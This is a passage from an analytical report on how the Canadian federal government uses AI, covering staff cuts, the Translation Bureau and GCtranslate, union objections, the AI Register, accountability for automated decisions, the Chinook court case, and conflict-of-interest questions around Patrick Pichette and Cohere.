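Using the time saved to cut jobs is harder. Suppose the pay assistant's cases took up 30 per cent of an advisor's week. Saving 22 per cent of that time would free 6.6 per cent of the week, so about 15 advisors would have to use the assistant to save the equivalent of one job's hours. The department would then have to reorganize the work to remove that job, and it might reasonably prefer to use the time on its backlog.

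Several departments plan to use the time they save for other work. Fisheries and Oceans expects digital tools to give its officers more time for enforcement. Justice wants AI to help with growing demand for legal services, and the tax agency wants its staff to take on complex cases. These are all good uses of staff time, but time spent on other work cannot also be counted as a payroll saving.

Some of the savings come from doing less work, not from using AI. Statistics Canada will collect some data less often and in less detail, and the tax agency is closing units that handled the carbon rebate and the digital services tax, both of which have ended.

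The finance department said in a Government of Canada briefing that it expected its own cuts, which include more automation, to have no significant effect on service, but it is a policy department with few public counters or phone lines. *Mark Carney Thinks AI Will Save Money* (2026), an analysis of the government's plans in The Tyee, raises the concern that automated systems handle complicated cases badly and make it hard for caseworkers to step in, so anxious clients phone and the lines jam. The Quebec government has spent millions on a private firm to take the extra calls. If that happened federally, the department would show savings on caseworkers while the calls were paid for from another budget.

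*Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts* (Macdonald, 2026), published by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, is the broadest account of the cuts' effects. It lists 282 accounts from frontline workers by department and groups them under themes such as longer waits, weaker law enforcement and compromised safety. AI is not one of the themes. Macdonald puts the total cutbacks at $54 billion over four years. The workers' accounts can show where a service is failing, but not how common the failures are. They help in judging whether the government can shrink without harming services, but they don't show whether AI caused the harm or prevented worse.

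The timing is the weakest part of the government's case. A quarter of the planned cut had happened by March 2025, the month the Treasury Board Secretariat published its AI strategy. The Secretariat attributes that decline to attrition and an earlier savings exercise. By March 2026, 60 per cent of the cut was complete, but GCtranslate's wider rollout had not begun and the launch of Digital Transformation Canada was almost six months away.

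How departments cut jobs also has little to do with AI. Who leaves through attrition, early retirement or expired contracts depends on people's age, plans and type of contract. The cuts could therefore fall on a unit where no AI tool works rather than on one where a tool does.

The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, which screens airline passengers, plans to introduce automated detection of prohibited items. Its entry in the review says that savings "will materialize once these technologies have been integrated", after extensive testing. This is a better order than in most other entries, which don't say that the technology must be in place before the savings are made.

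On this evidence, AI has so far caused little of the reduction. It has mainly given the government a reason to expect that the remaining staff will cope, but it is not yet clear whether they will.

### The Translation Bureau

The link between AI and jobs is easiest to see at the Translation Bureau, the part of Public Services and Procurement Canada that translates and interprets for departments and private clients and runs GCtranslate. The bureau intends to shed 339 employees through attrition over five years, according to a document on its 2025 to 2030 business plan that Morrison (2026) reported on in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*. The stated reason is the bureau's financial viability.

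That reason is different from saying that software can now do the work, but AI could still be part of the cause. If public servants run more of their documents through GCtranslate, departments may order fewer translations, leaving the bureau with less work and less reason to replace translators who retire. This could happen even if the machine's translations were worse, because the bureau's finances would improve while employees in other departments spent time fixing errors or readers put up with them.

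Translation quality therefore matters a good deal, and the early signs are mixed at best. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) presented the tool in June as a help to public servants. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many errors in the tool's first six months. Human translators make errors too, so a fair test would compare their error rates with the tool's on the same documents, count serious mistakes separately, and measure how long a translator needs to correct the machine's draft.

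The bureau's five-year plan to shrink also came too early. It began in 2025, before GCtranslate had been shown to work well across government. Because the bureau is relying on attrition, it can start hiring again if the tool performs poorly, though it may struggle to find experienced people. Semah (2026), in *Traduction*, describes a profession under pressure from budget cuts and AI at once, which is unlikely to attract many newcomers.

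On October 20, 2026, three federal unions held a rare joint news conference on Parliament Hill with Bloc Québécois and New Democratic MPs to oppose the bureau's cuts. They argued that the cuts were harming French (Rebei, 2026, *« Le français en paye le prix »*). One union had already accused the government of hypocrisy for cutting translators while defending French-language standards in trade talks with the United States.

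### What ministers and unions say

When ministers discuss AI and staffing, they usually talk about better service. Champagne, the finance minister, said the planned digital office would help government "deliver smarter, faster, and more effectively", Global Government Forum reported. Nine months later, Treasury Board president Shafqat Ali used nearly the same words to defend the spending review. In his general remarks about efficiency, Solomon does not say how many federal posts AI might replace, and the jobs target in AI for All does not include such a figure. The budget also gives no number for job losses due to AI, although it describes a "leaner public service" as more productive.

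The unions link AI to job cuts more directly. The Canadian Union of Public Employees, most of whose members work outside the federal public service, argues in its *Budget 2025* that the government plans to replace workers with AI "without proper consultation, transparency or accountability". It also warns of surveillance and of AI making employment decisions. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, in its *Canada Strong?*, expects a smaller and more automated government.

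The unions' complaint about consultation has some merit. In the budget, the government said departments would tell employees and their bargaining agents about the savings measures in the following weeks. By then, cabinet had made the main decisions. The government can reply that unions helped write the rules for what happens next. Its *Budget 2025 and the Public Service* says the government developed or negotiated the workforce adjustment provisions with employee representatives.

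The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), which represents many federal scientists and technology staff, objects to using AI as a "quick fix". According to PIPSC's *What Budget 2025 really means for Canada*, most federal AI and digital work still goes through professional-services contracts. If so, cutting staff and buying AI could move spending from salaries to suppliers. The government, however, has promised to cut spending on management and other consulting by 20 per cent within three years, and Shared Services Canada plans to retrain staff so that it needs fewer contractors.

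Retraining is a weakness for the government, because it has asked employees to learn new tools while counting lower discretionary spending on training among the review's savings. Of the 4,854 departing employees who had chosen an option under the adjustment rules by October, 1,301 took one with an education allowance. The allowance helps them prepare for another job but does little for the colleagues who take over their work.

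In August 2026, the Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC) said that of the 14,000 members who had received notices, 71 per cent were women (Pringle, 2026, *Federal union says women overrepresented in public service job cuts*). Women made up 56 per cent of the federal workforce in March, but PSAC's membership may include a higher share of women than that, so a comparison with its own membership would be fairer. The union called for a halt to the cuts, real consultation beforehand and a breakdown of the figures by equity group.

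The Treasury Board Secretariat would not comment on PSAC's data. Ali's spokesperson said that only some employees who receive notices lose their jobs, and that departments must still meet their employment equity obligations. He is right about the notices, since by October departments had sent 26,514 of them for 10,202 filled posts, and Statistics Canada had sent more than four for every post it was cutting through the adjustment process. This does not answer the complaint about women, because notices can be unevenly distributed whether or not layoffs follow, but publishing departures by gender would.

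The October news conference came just before collective bargaining, so it is too early to judge what the new round will bring on AI. Existing agreements give permanent employees an adjustment process when their jobs are at risk. That process does not cover term employees, the largest group among the losses so far. An AI clause that protected only permanent staff would also leave term employees unprotected, and they are the easiest to let go when a department expects a new tool to take over some of its work.

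## What the government discloses about its AI systems, and who answers for them

Anyone who wants to know whether a department uses AI for some task can start with the AI Register, the government's public list of AI systems. Treasury Board president Shafqat Ali published it on November 28, 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes a register of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use.

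Each entry gives the system's purpose, its current or intended use, and whether the department or a supplier built it. *AI Register Explorer* (Hazlitt, 2026), an independent site for searching the same data, also shows whether a system is running and whether it handles personal information.

The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers. Before the launch, an official told Global News that the government did not want to record "every time an analyst uses Copilot to help write an email". That is reasonable, but the exclusion is based on the type of product, even though the risk depends on how the product is used.

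The government assembled the register from material it already had, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so some of the information had already been released to people who asked for it. The Government of Canada (2025) calls the register a "minimum viable product" with only basic content, warns that some entries are incomplete, and plans no updates to this version. A reader in December 2026 therefore can't assume the list is complete.

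A second version of the federal AI register is due by the end of 2026, and drafting was on schedule in June, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The commitment is for a register that covers how each model was trained, what data it uses, how the department measures success, and what it does about bias, privacy and security. The public could comment on the design from January to March, and the Secretariat promised to report on the responses in the fall. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa considers a federal register significant because few countries have one. Her examples include the Dutch register, a searchable database that also covers municipal governments.

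The Finance Department's tariff tool collects and processes responses to tariff consultations, summarizes industry data, and drafts first replies for analysts and stakeholders, according to a government document that Global News reported on before the register's launch. From this short description, a manufacturer that objected to a tariff would learn that software may have processed its submission, but not which model did so, whether an analyst also read the original, or how often the summaries leave out something important. The register's basic fields would add who built the tool and whether it is running, but the manufacturer would still need test results to judge whether to worry.

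### Assessments, records requests, contracts and committees

For systems under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the published Algorithmic Impact Assessment is much more useful than a register entry. The assessment for the federal pay assistant gives the reason for the project, the risk score and the department's doubtful answer about economic harm. Readers can dispute that answer because the department had to publish it. Tools outside the directive don't need an assessment, and neither do the Canada Revenue Agency's systems.

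The Access to Information Act covers much more. For $5, anyone in Canada can ask a department for its records, and the department has 30 days to reply unless it extends the deadline. The Logic used such requests to obtain internal memos about Cohere. The memos showed that the industry department hosted a full-day workshop in May 2025, where the company demonstrated North, its AI product for workplaces. The department's technology staff were testing North for a possible pilot and trying a competing platform built in-house. The government signed its memorandum with Cohere three months after the workshop.

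Access to information requests work best for people who already know what to ask for. Departments can also withhold a supplier's confidential business information, which may include the price or test results a requester most wants.

National Defence, Public Services and Procurement Canada, and Transport Canada have also explored AI tools that help redact records when processing these requests, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). The Secretariat has not adopted such a tool itself and says access professionals review every file, whatever technology they use. Requiring departments to disclose when software suggested a redaction would be worthwhile, because the person who receives a blacked-out page cannot tell.

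Federal institutions must publish contracts worth more than $10,000. The listings usually give the supplier, date and total value, but not enough information to judge the purchase. The Logic reported that neither the government nor Cohere released the financial terms when the industry department bought North. The department has about 5,900 employees, so the price per user would be one of the first things another department wanted to know.

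MPs have a better route, because a committee can call ministers and officials and ask follow-up questions. Solomon has appeared before at least two committees. *Evidence* (2026), from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, records his appearance on February 5 during a study of AI and its regulation. He also appeared before the science committee, at the meeting covered in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Science and Research*. But Solomon runs few of the systems MPs might ask about. If a benefits tool is faulty, they would do better to question the minister or deputy head of the department that uses it.

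Question period is less useful for this purpose. In a note from June 2026, the Secretariat suggests that Ali answer a general question about AI in three sentences, the last of which refers the questioner to the register. A written question about a named system is more likely to produce new information.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Someone who receives a wrong decision can challenge it without proving that software caused the mistake. An Employment Insurance claimant can ask for reconsideration and then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal. A taxpayer can file an objection and then go to the Tax Court. Where no other appeal exists, the usual remedy is judicial review in the Federal Court, which examines whether the decision was reasonable and the process was fair. A successful applicant normally gets a new decision, not compensation. A person can also sue the government for negligence,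 but that is slower and harder.

Inside government, responsibility is spread over several people:

| Who | What they answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The official | The individual decision, including one that a tool helped prepare | Their managers; a tribunal or court reviews the reasons |
| The deputy head | The department's systems and its compliance with Treasury Board rules | The minister, the Treasury Board and parliamentary committees |
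| The minister | Everything the department does | Parliament |
| The supplier | What the contract promises | The department |

The supplier usually owes the citizen nothing directly. If its model produces a false summary and an official relies on it, the citizen's complaint is against the department, which can then try to recover its losses under the contract. This is good for the citizen, who should not have to work out which company's software failed, but worse for the department if its contract gives it no right to test the product.

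It is hardest to see who is responsible when a system makes a decision without human involvement, especially at Level I, where the department does not have to tell people that the decision was automated. A senior official is still responsible for the program, but people who do not know that a machine made the decision are unlikely to ask how it was tested.

Another gap is responsibility for wrong advice. If the tax agency's chatbot gives a false answer about a deduction, the taxpayer still owes the tax the law requires. The agency can cancel penalties and interest caused by its own mistake, but the taxpayer has to apply and would be wise to keep a copy of the conversation.

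### Chinook and the Federal Court

Chinook, a tool for visa officers, is a hard case for both the definitions and the remedies. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada developed it in 2018 to deal with growing numbers of applications. It puts information from the department's case management system into a spreadsheet, so officers can review many applicants without opening each file screen by screen. It can also generate refusal notes with standard wording. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions.

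The department is probably right that Chinook is not AI in the usual sense, since a spreadsheet can display, sort and fill in text without a model that learns from data. (The department does use AI elsewhere, for tasks such as data matching, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.) But the directive also covers automation that is not AI, including tools that only summarize a client's file. Chinook comes close to doing that, and the refusal wording goes beyond summarizing. The department's best argument for an exemption is that it developed Chinook before the directive's cutoff date in April 2020, but that argument fails if it has significantly changed the tool since then.

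In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man whose work permit application had been refused argued that the use of Chinook made the decision unfair and unreasonable. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court rejected the argument. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, a description the department would dispute, but found that an officer had made the decision. He held that the use of AI was irrelevant to the court's task of deciding whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable on the record.

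This approach is sensible because the court should judge a refusal by whether it is reasonable, not by whether the officer used a spreadsheet. The applicant can still win if the standard wording ignores the evidence in the file. The weakness is that the court sees only what is on the record. In evidence filed in court, the department has described the spreadsheets as temporary working material and said that the officer's final notes are saved to the case system. An applicant may therefore have no way to show what the tool displayed or left out.

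A single court case is also a poor way to find a pattern. If a tool led officers to refuse more applicants from one country, each refusal might look reasonable on its own. Finding the problem would take statistics on thousands of decisions, ideally compiled by someone outside the department.

### Pichette, Cohere and Inovia Capital

The purchase of shared tools now depends heavily on Patrick Pichette, the head of Digital Transformation Canada. On November 19, 2026, MPs on the House government operations committee questioned him about Cohere and one of its investors, Inovia Capital, the venture capital firm where he had been a partner.

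*MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Pichette said he had left Cohere's board when he took the job in September and had not been in contact with the company since. He had resigned from Inovia and played no part in its latest investment in Cohere. His own Inovia investments would go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks", where someone else would manage them without telling him about the trades. Decisions involving Cohere would go to his agency's chief operating officer. *Canada's 'digital transformation' chief took job for $1 a year* (The Canadian Press, 2026) adds that he called himself a "passive shareholder" in Inovia and said he was working closely with the conflict of interest and ethics commissioner. He plans to give his government stipend to charity.

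Inovia said in September that Patrick Pichette's remaining interest in its funds would be held in a trust, according to BetaKit's *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency*. Eleven weeks after his appointment, he was already running the agency but still setting up the trust. The Conflict of Interest Act generally allows 120 days for this, so he was not late.

Pichette also acknowledged that he had known over the summer, before taking the job, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment. In October the government announced that it would put up to $1.6 billion into the company, in a financing round whose named investors also included Inovia. He told MPs he had no idea whether Inovia still had money in Cohere, but that claim is hard to give much weight because the announcement was public.

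Conservative MP Dan Mazier asked about advice Pichette had given the government in November 2025. Pichette was then on Solomon's AI strategy task force, and ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* lists him as an Inovia partner. Hemmadi reported that Pichette urged Canada in his submission to make Cohere its "national LLM champion, and fuel it with large-revenue contracts". Pichette now runs the organization that could award some of those contracts.

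The Conservative critic for AI, Leslyn Lewis, had attacked the appointment in September. She cited Pichette's donation of the maximum allowed to Mark Carney's Liberal leadership campaign, and possible conflicts of interest because his former firm makes its money from AI and software startups. The donation is weak evidence of how he will buy software. The financial interest is the more serious complaint, although nothing reported from the hearing shows that he has favoured Cohere in office.

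The Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025) defends blind trusts and screens, which keep office holders out of certain files, by arguing that in general they let the government recruit people from the private sector while protecting the integrity of decisions. Both help, but the owner of a blind trust still knows what went into it, and a stake in a venture fund can be hard to sell. A chief operating officer also normally reports to the chief executive, and so is an awkward choice to decide alone on a company the chief executive has championed.

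Many decisions could also affect Cohere without naming it, such as the requirements for the government's shared AI toolkit or the weight given to Canadian ownership. A stronger screen would cover these decisions too and send them to someone who does not work for Pichette. The public would still not know how much money is at stake. At a House of Commons committee, an MP noted that people can see which companies an office holder had shares in but not what the shares were worth. The ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, replied that Parliament had chosen to leave the handling of such assets to him.

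The investment in Cohere is hard to check. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which negotiated the investment for the government, declined to release the terms. At the reported valuation of $35.7 billion, the full amount would buy roughly 4 per cent of the company, but the government has not confirmed its stake. Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters and create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada. Lewis wants to know what happens if the company is sold or breaks those promises. Adam Chambers, another Conservative MP, welcomed Cohere's growth but asked why it needed public money when private investors were willing. These are fair questions, and the government could answer most of them by publishing a summary of the terms.

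### Policy, statute and what critics want

Statutes set out the rights to request records and see contracts, as well as the conflict-of-interest rules, but not the main duties specific to AI. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issues the directive under its general powers over government management, so it can weaken or withdraw the directive without a vote in Parliament. The register comes from a strategy and an open-government commitment, which are even easier to drop.

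The case for using policy rather than law is that policy can be changed faster as technology develops. In June 2025 the government told the House that it would renew its public service AI strategy every two years to keep up with technical advances, according to openparliament.ca. The Secretariat has also revised the directive to strengthen it. A 2019 law that defined AI in detail would have fitted today's systems badly, and might have given departments a reason to do only what it required.

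But the government can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them, and the Treasury Board has reasons to do so. It wants departments to adopt AI and find savings, but it also sets the safeguards that slow them down. Courts generally treat internal policies as guidance, so a breach of the directive does not automatically make a decision unlawful. A statute could give people enforceable rights to notice, an explanation and human review, and it could cover the tax agency, which the directive cannot.

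Parliament has not come close to passing a law on how federal departments use AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, tabled in 2022, would have exempted federal institutions, and it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government describes two newer bills, C-36 as protecting personal information and C-34 as setting rules for social media and some chatbots. Neither description mentions decisions by departments.

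A short statute seems the best option. It could require a register, notice, an explanation and independent audits, while leaving the scoring and technical tests to the Treasury Board. Ministers could then update the details but not abolish the duties.

In October 2025, more than 120 groups and individuals signed an open letter criticizing the consultation on the national AI strategy. According to Lunau (2026) in *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, they said that the survey favoured business interests and that the task force lacked human rights and civil liberties representatives. They wanted more time, a rewritten survey and a review of the task force's membership. Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance at the University of Alberta, compared the process to a "checkbox exercise".

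The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives objects to the speed of adoption. Its *Alternative federal budget 2026-27* (2026) grants that AI tools show promise in some areas but argues that they already cause harm in others, and that Canadians are "justifiably skeptical" of the rollout. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines what the register reveals, omits and obscures. Unions want consultation before departments bring in tools that affect jobs.

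The government replies that it has consulted widely and already discloses a good deal. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* cites more than 11,300 responses to the strategy consultation and 32 reports from the task force. Ali's prepared answer on the public service relies on the strategy, existing policies and the register. The number of responses does not settle the complaint about who was on the task force or how the survey questions were worded. The register helps people find out that a system exists, but it does not make anyone outside the department responsible for checking whether the system works.

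Independent checks on federal AI systems might not require a new office. The auditor general can already examine these systems, and her staff asked the tax agency's chatbot six questions and found a problem that years of usage figures had not revealed. The privacy commissioner can investigate how departments handle personal information. But both choose what to examine from a wide range of subjects, and neither has a standing duty to review high-impact AI systems. Parliament could give one of them that duty, along with the money and technical staff to carry it out.
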